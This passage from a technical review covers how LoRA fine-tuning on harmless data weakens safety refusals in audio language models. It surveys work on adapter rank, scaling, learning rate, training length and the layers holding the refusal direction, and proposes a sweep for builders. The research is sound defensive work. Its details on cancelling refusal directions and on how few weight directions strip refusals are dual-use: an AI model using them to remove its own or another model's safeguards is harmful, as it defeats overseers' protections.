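Roh and colleagues propose two defences. The first is to train on the clips farthest from harmful prompts. In Audio Flamingo 3, all six of these training sets lowered the AdvBench rate. In Kimi-Audio, four of the six did, including all three chosen by wording. None did in Qwen2.5-Omni, where the rate started close to zero.

Selecting clips this way requires no change to the model, but builders should treat it as reducing the risk, not removing it. It's also unclear how much the selection reduces speech ability, because the reasoning test covered only models trained on close clips. One apparent success in Qwen2.5-Omni, a Do-Not-Answer rate of 1.73% against 3.41% before training, is probably a copying error, because the 1.73% and the figure beside it are identical to the AdvBench results for the same runs.

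The second defence is a system prompt, added after training, that tells the model to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests and explain why. It worked well on the three models from the reasoning test:

| Model | AdvBench, without and with prompt | Do-Not-Answer, without and with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.42% / 0.00% | 21.41% / 5.86% |
| Kimi-Audio | 65.58% / 0.00% | 17.78% / 0.43% |
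| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.09% / 0.58% | 24.92% / 5.92% |

This is better evidence than the frozen encoder that the models can still recognise harmful requests, unless the prompt just made them refuse everything. Roh and colleagues did not test the prompt on harmless requests. A builder would need to do that before relying on such a prompt, for example with the harmful-sounding but innocent clips that Yang, Chun and colleagues collected in *AOR-Bench*.

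The system prompt was not tested on the runs with each model's worst AdvBench result, which were 87.12% in Kimi-Audio, 37.69% in Qwen2.5-Omni and 32.12% in Audio Flamingo 3. On Do-Not-Answer, Qwen2.5-Omni's rate after adapter training was still higher with the prompt than the original model's without it.

### Follow-up since April 2026

No replication of the study appears to have been published by early December 2026. Foo and Lee cite it but did not repeat its training runs. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) agree in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* that most audio models inherit their safety training from text, but their discussion of attacks during training covers poisoned data and hidden triggers, not the loss of refusals after training on harmless data.

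Newer work on text models has found similar variation between conditions. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models fine-tuned on harmless data translated across nine languages. The effect on safety depended heavily on both the training language and the test language, and in some settings the models complied with harmful prompts four times as often. Roh and colleagues tested harmful requests only in English and in one synthetic voice, so the rates they measured may not apply to people who use audio models in other languages.

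## Setting the size of the update: rank, scaling and training length

Roh and colleagues used only one rank for each model, so their results can't show whether a lower rank would have preserved more refusals. Rank only caps the number of independent directions in the update, though builders often treat it as a measure of how much an adapter can change a model. The effect on refusals also depends on the directions themselves, the size of the trained weights and the scaling factor applied to the update.

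### A toy case

Consider a single adapted matrix whose output goes straight into the activations where researchers measure the refusal direction. Let *u* be that direction, scaled to length 1, and let *x* be the input to the matrix when the model reads a harmful request. The adapter shifts the refusal signal by

*s* = (α/*r*) × [(*u* · *b*₁)(*a*₁ · *x*) + … + (*u* · *b*ᵣ)(*a*ᵣ · *x*)]

where *b*₁ to *b*ᵣ are the columns of *B*, and *a*₁ to *a*ᵣ are the rows of *A*. Each term is the product of two overlaps, one between the update and the refusal direction and one between the update and the input. The rank sets the number of terms but not their size.

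For example, suppose the model refuses when the signal is above 4, and a harmful request normally produces a signal of 6. A rank-1 adapter has a scaling factor of 2, with *u* · *b* = −0.5 and *a* · *x* = 3. The shift is 2 × (−0.5) × 3 = −3, so the signal falls to 3 and the model answers. A rank-8 adapter whose eight columns are all at right angles to *u* leaves the signal at 6, however large the adapter's entries are, because every term in the shift is zero.

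The overlap with the input matters as much. If the rows of *A* overlap with the connector's vectors but not with those of typed words, *a* · *x* will be large for a spoken request and close to zero for a typed one. The adapter would then weaken refusals of spoken requests but not typed ones.

The toy case covers only one layer. In a real model, later layers can turn a shift at right angles to the refusal direction into one that affects refusals. An adapter on a query matrix also acts less directly, because it changes which positions the model attends to.

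Harmless training data does not aim at refusals, so it is not obvious why the update should overlap with them. Li and colleagues offer an explanation. They write *W*ₛ for the part of a weight matrix that responds most strongly to harmful prompts, and assume that harmless training prompts also activate it, with a strength above γ. If *G* is the gradient that drives the update, then

‖*W*ₛ*G*ᵀ‖ > γσ

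where σ is the smallest singular value of the loss gradient at the layer's output. Unless σ is zero, the update will respond to some of the same inputs as the safety weights.

The bound doesn't depend on rank, so it applies to small adapters too. But it is weak when σ is small, as it may well be in practice. It also covers only the input side of the toy formula and doesn't show that the update weakens refusal.

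### How few directions refusals need

A low rank may not protect refusals, because the evidence suggests that a few directions are enough to remove them. *LoX* (2025) describes an experiment that kept only the largest few directions of the change that safety training made to a model's weights. Three directions were enough to bring the harmful-answer rate to 0% in most of the models tested, and six were enough in a Llama model that had more safety training. A rank-8 adapter therefore has enough directions to cancel a change of this kind, if its training happens to move the weights the opposite way.

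Refusals can also be added with a very small update. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained reasoning models on harmful requests paired with refusals. They compared several ranks on a 14-billion-parameter model and saved a checkpoint after each of ten passes over the data. Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on a mathematics test and close to the best on a science test. Full fine-tuning on the same kind of data changed the model along many more directions. In most layers, the stable rank of the change (a measure of how many directions carry most of it) was about 40 to 100.

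This training aimed directly at refusals, so it shows what one direction can do, not what speech training will do. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory is more relevant to drift. In a simplified linear model, they find that choosing a higher rank than the new task needs damages an older ability roughly in proportion to

(rank used − rank needed) / (dimension of the older ability)

If a speech task needed rank 4, a rank-8 adapter would have 4 surplus directions and a rank-64 adapter would have 60, or 15 times as many. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's linear model, reasoning suffers little because it has a high dimension. Refusals seem to have a low dimension, so the formula would predict that surplus rank harms them more. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not use it to predict harm to refusals, and a linear model is only a rough guide to a transformer.

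Experiments in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* suggest that an update's effect depends on how much it overlaps with the directions the original model uses, as well as on its size. An adapter trained on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful-answer rate on one test from 40.05% to 7.80% and barely changed the model's conversation score. Full fine-tuning cut the rate to 0.05% but lowered the conversation score from 7.65 to 6.64. The safety adapter's directions were largely at right angles to the original model's, more so than those of adapters trained on code or finance. Like the code and finance adapters, a speech adapter is trained for a task, so it may interfere with the backbone more than a safety adapter does.

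### When a change of rank is also a change of scale

Many comparisons of rank also change the scaling factor. If a builder leaves α at 16 and raises the rank from 8 to 64, the scaling factor falls from 2 to 0.25. The table compares this with two other conventions.

| Rank | Factor with α fixed at 16 | Factor with α = 2*r* | Factor of 1/√*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.354 |
| 16 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
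| 64 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 256 | 0.0625 | 2 | 0.0625 |

An eightfold cut in the scaling factor is large, given that halving SALMONN's factor after training restored much of its ability to follow instructions. A cut before training has a less predictable effect, because training can compensate with larger entries in *A* and *B*. Since adjusting α works much like adjusting the learning rate, the rank-64 adapter may train more slowly. If the model then kept more of its refusals than it did with the rank-8 adapter, a builder might wrongly conclude that higher ranks are safer.

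*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) still varies rank in this way while testing a defence against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. With α fixed at 16, the defence worked well from rank 4 to rank 32 but slightly less well at 64. The scaling factor fell from 4 to 0.25 over the same range. The researchers present the result as an effect of rank, but a weaker update might also leave more of a backdoor in place.

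Keeping the factor constant removes this confound but does not make the ranks fully comparable. The shift in the toy case is a sum of *r* terms, so a higher-rank adapter can produce a larger total from entries of the same size. A factor of 1/√*r* is a compromise that falls as the rank rises, but more slowly than 1/*r*. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, considers 1/*r* too aggressive because it slows learning at high ranks.

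A builder can separate the two effects by training four adapters, at ranks 8 and 64, each with scaling factors of 2 and 0.25. This means setting α to 16 and 2 at rank 8, and to 128 and 16 at rank 64. If refusals depend on the factor and not the rank, changing the rank alone will not protect them.

### Learning and forgetting at different ranks

The most thorough comparison of ranks measures general ability, not refusals. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256, and with full fine-tuning. They set α to twice the rank, so the scaling factor was always 2, and put adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. They also searched for a good learning rate for each method, so a poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain differences between the methods.

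Adapters with higher ranks learned more. After four passes over about 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, models with adapters solved 35.8% of test problems at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight passes.

The model also forgot more when trained with higher-rank adapters. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and basic science. After training on the programming questions, the model scored 50.9% with a rank-64 adapter and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. The difference nearly vanished at high rank in mathematics training, where the model scored 56.7% with a rank-256 adapter and 55.9% with full fine-tuning after 16 passes through the data. The model generally forgot more with longer training.

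Biderman and colleagues found no single pattern across their four datasets in the trade-off between learning new abilities and forgetting old ones. On the programming questions, the rank-256 adapter learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. On the mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off. Low rank may therefore protect old abilities partly by limiting how much the model learns.

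Kalajdzievski makes that claim more strongly. Kalajdzievski trained Llama-2-7B-chat at six ranks from 8 to 256, for 260 steps of 32 examples each, using two datasets. One was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers from GPT models, and the other was 100 recent news articles. The measure of forgetting was how poorly the trained model predicted the original model's next-token choices on Wikipedia text. Forgetting rose almost linearly as the loss on the training task fell. For OpenOrca, forgetting rose by about 0.17 for each 0.1 fall in that loss, regardless of rank.

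The study also fits forgetting *F* to the number of trained weights *P* and the number of steps *N*:

*F* = *s* − *c* [(*a*/*P*)^*p* + (*b*/*N*)^*q*]^*k*

All the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Doubling the rank doubles *P*, so the two variables correspond to the builder's choices of rank and training length. Forgetting rises with both, but at a decreasing rate. The exponent *q* for steps is larger than the exponent *p* for weights (0.147 vs. 0.035 for OpenOrca and 0.104 vs. 0.046 for news). Training length may therefore matter more than rank over the range tested, although *a* and *b* also affect the comparison.

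If refusals followed this law, lowering the rank or stopping early would preserve them only by making the model worse at speech. But the law may not hold that widely. Kalajdzievski reports that the straight-line relationship tends to underestimate forgetting for other fine-tuning methods and for very different numbers of trained weights. Refusals may also behave differently from predictions of Wikipedia text.

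### Where refusals part from general forgetting

Kalajdzievski checked refusals only at rank 8, the setting with the least forgetting. The original model refused 32 of 50 requests from AdvBench. The model trained on news refused 24, and the one trained on OpenOrca refused 16. Neither trained model refused a request that the original had answered. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all eight of the news model's changes would go the same way less than 1% of the time.

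A rank of 8 therefore doesn't guarantee that refusals will survive, even in a run of 260 steps. Measuring general forgetting is also a poor substitute for counting refusals, since the news model lost more of its reasoning ability but the OpenOrca model lost more refusals. Kalajdzievski suggests that this is because OpenOrca trains a model to follow instructions. Most speech instruction data also trains models to follow instructions.

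The size of the loss is less certain, because Kim and colleagues found almost none after full fine-tuning of the same chat model on ORCA data. The way the two studies prompted the model may partly explain the difference. Before fine-tuning, the model refused only 64% of requests in Kalajdzievski's study, whereas Qi and colleagues found that it almost never gave a fully harmful answer to their requests. A prompt that differs from the format used in safety training could weaken refusals before any fine-tuning.

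Newer studies confirm that harmless adapter training can weaken safety, but their results differ on how much. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after ordinary adapter training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used the same problems and Llama model, but the model's rate of harmful answers rose only from 5.11% to 6.93%.

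The second study, by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, is one of the few to vary rank and measure safety. They trained four chat models at ranks 16 and 64, with α equal to the rank, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes. They tested the models on 1,840 harmful questions and had Llama Guard 3 judge the answers. The curves average over the two ranks and two placements, so the curves do not show the effect of rank. The table gives the share of harmful answers for the checkpoint with the best task accuracy.

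| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.39% | 5.11% | 27.01% | 6.80% |
| GSM8K (worked solutions) | 11.23% | 6.93% | 8.46% | 7.03% |
| Science10k (reasoned answers) | 10.76% | 3.62% | 14.15% | 5.71% |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 17.14% | 7.78% | 5.18% | 7.10% |
| ARC (one letter) | 10.65% | 6.51% | 48.74% | 35.76% |

Many of these changes are small, and some are improvements. The two large rises, for the Qwen models trained on ARC, are probably false positives. Those models often answered harmful questions with a single letter, as they had learned to do in training, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers to catch such cases.

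Speech training data contains many short, fixed answers, so the same mistake is easy to make there. It may explain part of Kimi-Audio's high rate after training on one-letter answers. Roh and colleagues used a different judge, but someone should still read the model's answers before treating that rate as evidence of lost refusals.

Compliance and harmful answers can also move in opposite directions during training. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the share of harmful answers often fell between the first and fifth passes over the training data while the share of requests the model complied with rose. A builder who tracked only harmful answers would have wrongly concluded that the model was recovering.

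Image generation offers a loose analogy. *SPQR* (2025) benchmarks safety-trained image generators by fine-tuning them on harmless pictures and checking whether they start producing inappropriate images again. Adapters with a default rank of 8 and a scaling factor of 2 made some generators less safe, though others, trained with different safety methods, held up well. In a separate test, safety generally fell smoothly as the learning rate rose. Image generators do not refuse in words, so these results are weak evidence of how many refusals a speech model would lose.

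### Learning rate, batch size and passes

The evidence that training settings affect refusals is stronger for the learning rate than for rank. Kim and colleagues varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes in full fine-tuning on Dolly, and gave the slower settings extra passes to reach similar usefulness. With a learning rate of 0.00005, Llama-2-7B-chat lost its refusals early, and further training did not restore them. With a rate of 0.00002, harmful answers fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, and usefulness stayed about the same. Larger batches and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches before each update, also helped.

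Better settings also helped models other than Llama. After default training on Dolly, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 63.46% of AdvBench requests and Phi-3 to 49.04%. Better settings lowered these rates to 13.27% and 18.27%. Those rates are still high, and the tuned models also did slightly worse on harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks.

Kim and colleagues also trained an adapter. Its harmful-answer rate on AdvBench was 3.72%, compared with 15.96% for full fine-tuning with default settings and 4.62% with tuned settings. Tuning therefore removed most of the adapter's advantage.

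Two further results support an explanation based on the size of the update. Across the researchers' runs, the harmful-answer rate tended to rise with the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights. They also added random noise to a chat model's weights. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model's refusals disappeared while its usefulness was still falling slowly. Random noise is not directed at refusals, so a large enough change can destroy them without any special overlap with them. In a smaller update, the direction probably matters more.

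*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports a similar effect: harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 0.00005. The training data were harmless Dolly examples chosen because they damage safety most. Harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 examples and then fell as the set grew, perhaps because the added examples were less damaging. It also peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20, so small batches were not always the worst.

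Refusals can weaken after only a few training examples. *Skin-Deep* (2026) studies adapter training on 5 to 200 harmless examples in seven text models. Qwen2.5-7B complied with none of the harmful requests before training, 4% after 5 examples and all of them after 10. By 25 examples, six of the seven models complied with every request, and the seventh complied with 96%. By contrast, Guo and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a harmful-answer rate of only 2.4% after adapter training on 100 examples.

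These results vary too much for the number of examples alone to be a useful measure of risk. The content of the examples, the learning rate and the number of passes all affect how far the weights move. The baselines also differed, since *Skin-Deep* reports a 30% compliance rate for Llama-3.1-8B before any training. Even so, a builder whose first checkpoint comes after several thousand steps could miss the whole change.

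In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harmful answers generally increased over the first one or two passes through the training data and then decreased, for reasons they say are unclear. Their results and those of Kim and colleagues suggest that stopping as early as possible is not a reliable safeguard, because training may end when harmful answers are near their peak.

### Training length in the audio experiments

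Roh and colleagues trained audio models on random samples of different sizes, which gives a rough picture of the effect of training length. The number of steps is the number of clips times the number of passes, divided by the batch size. For Audio Flamingo 3, with three passes and a batch size of 8, a quarter of the 6,083 SD-QA clips (about 1,521) gives 1,521 × 3 / 8, or about 570 steps. The table shows harmful-answer rates before training and after training on each sample size.

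| Model | Steps | AdvBench | Do-Not-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0 / 570 / 1,140 / 1,710 | 7.69 / 13.85 / 18.27 / 24.62% | 11.71 / 19.60 / 21.83 / 24.71% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0 / 570 / 1,140 / 1,710 | 0.19 / 5.19 / 12.31 / 10.96% | 3.41 / 19.28 / 22.36 / 21.94% |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 / 475 / 950 / 1,426 | 4.62 / 5.38 / 2.88 / 32.69% | 14.16 / 12.78 / 12.46 / 25.45% |

Audio Flamingo 3's rate on AdvBench rose by about one percentage point per 100 steps. The rise between 570 and 1,710 steps is too large to be sampling error from 520 prompts, although it could partly reflect differences between training runs. Kimi-Audio's rate, by contrast, hardly changed for 950 steps and then jumped.

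On Do-Not-Answer, most of the rise in Audio Flamingo 3 and nearly all of it in Qwen2.5-Omni happens in the first 570 steps. This fits evidence from text models that the refusal direction shifts most during early training, and is another reason to save early checkpoints.

The amount of data grew along with the number of steps, so their effects can't be separated in these results. Each row also combines separately trained models, not checkpoints from one run. A better test would compare nine passes over the same quarter of the clips with three passes over three-quarters of them, since both take about 1,710 steps. If the rates matched, the number of steps would be the more likely cause.

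The choice of clips mattered more than the number of steps, since Audio Flamingo 3's AdvBench rate after about 1,710 steps ranged from 1.35% to 32.12% depending on the clips. The trend also may not hold for full speech training, because Granite-speech's adapter trained for 660,000 steps, nearly 400 times as many as the longest run here.

### A sweep for a speech model

A builder who can afford only a few runs should vary the learning rate before the rank, because the evidence for its effect on refusals is better. A fuller sweep would cover rank and training length together:

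1. **Fix everything else.** Every run starts from the same backbone and connector, uses the same data order, batch size and placement, and has a scaling factor of 2. For ranks 8, 32 and 128, α is then 16, 64 and 256.
2. **Choose the learning rate from speech results.** The builder tries several rates at each rank and picks the one with the best speech accuracy on validation data, without looking at refusals. It is worth keeping the other runs, because they show how refusals respond to the learning rate.
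3. **Save checkpoints at widening intervals.** A suitable series is 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 steps, and so on to the end. The untrained adapter at step 0 provides the baseline for typed requests.
4. **Test every checkpoint for speech and safety.** The tests should cover speech accuracy, refusals of typed and spoken harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and off-topic or garbled replies.
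5. **Record the size of the update.** The norm of (α/*r*)*BA* for each adapted matrix shows whether a higher-rank adapter moved the weights further. The shift along the refusal direction shows whether the movement affected the refusal signal.

Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, so in step 3 a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not equivalent to a completed short run. Biderman and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each training length its own learning-rate schedule. Another option, which uses less compute, is to keep the rate constant after warm-up, choose a length from the checkpoints, and then train one complete run of that length to confirm the choice.

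The builder then sets a minimum speech accuracy and a maximum refusal rate for harmless requests. Among the checkpoints that meet both limits, the best is the one that refuses the largest share of harmful requests. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Checkpoint | Word error rate | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8, 3,000 steps | 5.9% | 93% | 4% |
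| Rank 8, 10,000 steps | 5.3% | 82% | 4% |
| Rank 32, 3,000 steps | 5.2% | 89% | 5% |
| Rank 32, 10,000 steps | 4.9% | 74% | 3% |

If the product needs a word error rate of 5.4% or lower and can refuse at most 5% of harmless requests, the choice is rank 32 at 3,000 steps. The rank-8 adapter keeps more refusals after the same number of steps, but only because it has learned less. By the time it transcribes well enough, it has lost more refusals than the rank-32 adapter. In a real sweep, the lower rank might keep more refusals at the required error rate, so the sweep needs to test combinations of rank and training length.

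The selected checkpoint will look somewhat better than it is, because choosing the best of many favours lucky results. The builder should therefore measure its refusal rate on harmful requests not used to choose it, and repeat training at the leading settings with new seeds. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that, in classifiers trained to flag unsafe prompts, the rate of wrongly flagged harmless prompts on unfamiliar data had a standard deviation of 8.8 to 19.6 percentage points between seeds.

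If refusals in a speech model varied by even the lower figure, a comparison with three runs per setting could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. The best qualifying checkpoints at the two ranks in the invented example are 7 points apart, which would not justify preferring one rank.

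## Choosing which layers and matrices to adapt

A builder has to choose which matrices and layers to adapt before sweeping rank and training length. No published speech study appears to have varied either choice and counted refusals. Roh and colleagues used only one combination per model. A builder therefore has to infer which to adapt from measurements inside finished speech models, experiments on text models, and speech recipes that report only accuracy.

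### Attention and feed-forward matrices

The attention part of a layer has four matrices. SALMONN adapts the query and value matrices. The other two are the key matrix, which works with the queries to select positions, and the output matrix, which writes the combined result back into the activations. An adapter on the query and key matrices could make a layer draw more on the audio and less on the typed instruction, but it would not directly change what the audio contributes to that layer.

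In most current backbones, the feed-forward part has gate and up matrices, which expand the activations at each position, and a down matrix, which compresses them back to their original size. An adapter on these matrices changes what the layer computes from the information already gathered at a position.

The choice of matrices also changes the adapter's size, because feed-forward matrices are much larger than attention matrices. The table gives adapter sizes calculated from the published dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, the backbone of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni.

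| Adapted matrices | Layers | Adapter weights at rank 16 | Rank that gives 40.4 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and value | All 28 | 5.0 million | 128 |
| All attention | All 28 | 10.1 million | 64 |
| All attention and feed-forward | First 14 | 20.2 million | 32 |
| All attention and feed-forward | All 28 | 40.4 million | 16 |

At a fixed rank, adapters in different placements can therefore differ in size by up to eight times. Matching their sizes requires different ranks, so neither a fixed-rank nor a matched-size comparison completely isolates the effect of placement.

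Experiments on text models suggest that feed-forward matrices contribute more to refusals than attention matrices do. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They tested up to 30 harmful prompts per benchmark, chosen because the safety-trained model refused them and the other model answered them. In a Qwen-based pair, the model without safety training refused 27 of 30 AdvBench requests after receiving the feed-forward weights, and 10 after receiving the attention weights. In a Llama pair, the figures were 17 and 0.

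Part of this gap may be due to size, since the feed-forward matrices in the Qwen-based pair hold about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices. The Qwen-based model also refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts with the copied feed-forward weights, but none with the copied attention weights.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a similar result when they trained reasoning models to refuse. Adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone gave about the same balance of safety and reasoning as adapters on every matrix, and adapting only the up matrix was enough.

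Attention adapters are not necessarily safe. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reports that query and key matrices are generally more entangled with alignment than the others. Even a matrix that contributes little to refusal behaviour can be easy for training to disturb. This matters for SALMONN and LTU-AS because their adapters change the query matrices.

Leaving the feed-forward matrices unadapted seems to make transcription only slightly less accurate. *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR* (2026) adapts the recogniser Whisper to one person with impaired speech. The word error rate was 29.5% with adapters on all the attention matrices and 27.4% when the feed-forward matrices were adapted too. *On the Role of Encoder Depth* (2026) uses a language backbone, which Whisper lacks. Adapters on the four attention matrices reduced total word errors for English and Dutch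 in all six conditions.

Tasks that need reasoning may lose more performance without feed-forward adapters. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), a text model still beat its unadapted version after the researchers removed its attention adapters. Removing the feed-forward adapters instead badly damaged its performance.

### The refusal margin in five speech models

Refusals of spoken requests depend on certain parts of a speech model, and Foo and Lee provide the best evidence of which ones. They took 588 harmful prompts in 14 categories from three text benchmarks and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same subject. For example, a request for malware might be paired with a question about how security staff contain it. They used a synthetic voice to convert all the prompts to speech.

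They measured refusal from the first token of the answer. Refusals usually begin with words such as "I'm" or "Sorry", and compliant answers with words such as "Sure" or "Here". The refusal margin is

*G* = log( *P*(refusal openings) / *P*(compliant openings) )

where each *P* is the total probability of the openings on a fixed list. Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin on harmful prompts was 6.85, so refusal openings were typically about 940 times as probable as compliant ones.

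Foo and Lee then estimated a refusal direction at several sites in the model, cancelled it at one site at a time and recorded how far the margin fell. They used some categories of harm to estimate the direction and others to test it. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose backbone has 28 layers. The last column shows each change in the margin as the factor by which the odds of the model opening with a refusal fell.

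| Site | Change in margin | Odds divided by about |
|---|---|---|
| Projector (the connector) | −0.013 | 1.01 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 | 1.1 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 | 12 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 | 1,200 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 | 9,800 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 | 230 |

Random directions changed the margin by no more than 0.02 at any site. The effect was still about half its maximum at layer 26, so the band includes the late layers where Roh and colleagues saw the refusal signal collapse. In each of the other four models (Audio Flamingo 3, Voxtral, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5), the largest effects were also in the backbone's middle or late layers, and the tested connector directions had little effect.

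The direction seems to come largely from the text model. Foo and Lee found that, at layer 16, cancelling a direction estimated from typed prompts while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of cancelling one estimated from speech. This makes evidence about layers from text models more relevant to speech, although every recording was a word-for-word reading of a text prompt.

The size of the effect depends on the harmless prompts. Foo and Lee generated theirs from templates, so the direction partly captured a difference in phrasing. With naturally worded harmless prompts, the change at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. It was still much larger than the change at layer 8, which was −0.03 with the same prompts.

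The margin also doesn't always determine what the model writes. Cancelling the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's, even though the margin changed similarly in all three. Foo and Lee caution that they located where the margin depends on the direction, not where the model computes a refusal.

The audio input still affects the margin, even though the effect at the projector was tiny. Replacing the speech encoder's output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7 in a test with 16 clips. The refusal information may reach the backbone in a form that the tested directions did not capture.

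The most important result for placement may be that cancelling the directions in layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, or 85% of the effect at layer 16 in the same run. Layer 15 accounts for some of that, but later layers may also compensate for a change in one earlier layer but not for changes in several. An adapter normally changes many layers at once, so the small effect at layer 8 alone doesn't show that adapters in the early layers are harmless.

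### Where text-model studies locate refusals

Studies of text models often place the important layers earlier than Foo and Lee do. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identifies a few consecutive middle layers crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these are layers 6 to 12 of 32. Zong and colleagues also copied the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, and copying layers 8 to 11 transferred the most refusals in all six of their searches.

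In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) took models that had lost their refusals and replaced the activations at one layer with those of the original model. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals returned once they did this at about layer 15 or 17.

| Study | What it located | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* | Telling malicious questions from normal ones | 6–12 of 32 |
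| Zong and colleagues | Feed-forward weights that transfer refusals | 8–11 of 28 and of 32 |
| Lee and colleagues | Shallowest layer where original activations restore refusals | About 15–17 of 32 |
| Foo and Lee | Dependence of the refusal margin | 14–26 of 28 |

The studies used different models and measured different things, so their results need not conflict. A backbone might detect a harmful request in its earlier layers and use that information to produce a refusal in later ones. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee could separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly at layer 8, but cancelling the direction there barely changed the margin.

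This makes it harder to find layers that are safe to adapt. A builder who avoided only layers 14 to 26 might still put adapters in the block that mattered most in Zong and colleagues' results. Avoiding every layer in the table would leave roughly the first six layers and perhaps the last one.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* and similar studies locate these layers by comparing activations, and a builder could use the same approach on a new backbone. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are at each layer, then selects the contiguous third of the layers over which that separation grows fastest. The method is meant to train the model to be safe, so it places adapters only in those layers. Someone building a speech model could use the same measurement to choose which layers to avoid, but would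 have to check that avoiding them preserves refusals.

### Sparing the layers on which refusals depend

Keeping adapters out of the middle and late layers should help preserve refusals if they depend on the weights there. *RefusalGuard* provides some support for this, reporting that ordinary fine-tuning disturbs the geometry of refusals most in the middle-to-late layers.

However, freezing a layer's weights does not freeze its input. Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so the activations after layer 16 are

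*h*₁₆ = *h*₄ + *f*₅ + *f*₆ + … + *f*₁₆

where *h*₄ is the activations after layer 4 and each *f* is what one of the later layers adds. If adapters in the first four layers change *h*₄, that change carries straight through to *h*₁₆. Every later layer also receives a different input and may add something different, although its weights are the same as before. The refusal signal can therefore fall at a layer that training never touched.

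Lee and colleagues tested layer freezing under much harsher conditions than speech training. They fine-tuned six text models on harmful requests with harmful answers, freezing every layer up to the depth at which restoring the original activations had brought refusals back. After a hundred harmful examples, all six models refused almost nothing, because training changed the unfrozen layers instead. When only the first four layers could change, refusal rates fell to 32% or less in every model.

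Unlike ordinary speech data, harmful answers directly train a model to comply. These results show that freezing can't guarantee refusals, but not that early-layer adapters trained on speech would remove them.

In a milder experiment, closer to what a speech team might face, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on data in which 5% of the examples were harmful. With the first 18 layers frozen, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. It also learned its task, with the loss on unseen examples falling from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56. When 15% of the examples were harmful, refusals fell to 14% or less. Freezing may therefore help a team whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples.

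Lee and colleagues describe the earlier freezing method from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* as largely preserving refusals that full fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data destroyed. This is the most encouraging evidence from text models for teams building speech models. But the comparison is with training every layer's weights, so it doesn't show how much freezing would help a team that already uses a small adapter.

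### The cost in speech accuracy

Speech tasks may need the same late layers as refusals. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs*, trained rank-16 adapters in Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni on multiple-choice questions about recordings. Information from the audio shaped the model's representation of the answer options mainly in early-to-middle layers. Training mostly strengthened the effect of those options on the final answer, in middle-to-late layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni this happened around layers 20 to 27, overlapping the band where the refusal margin is sensitive.

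Cho and colleagues also trained a separate adapter on each quarter of the layers. The table gives average accuracy on the three tests where training all the layers helped both models. On a fourth test, training had little effect on Qwen2-Audio and made Qwen2.5-Omni much worse.

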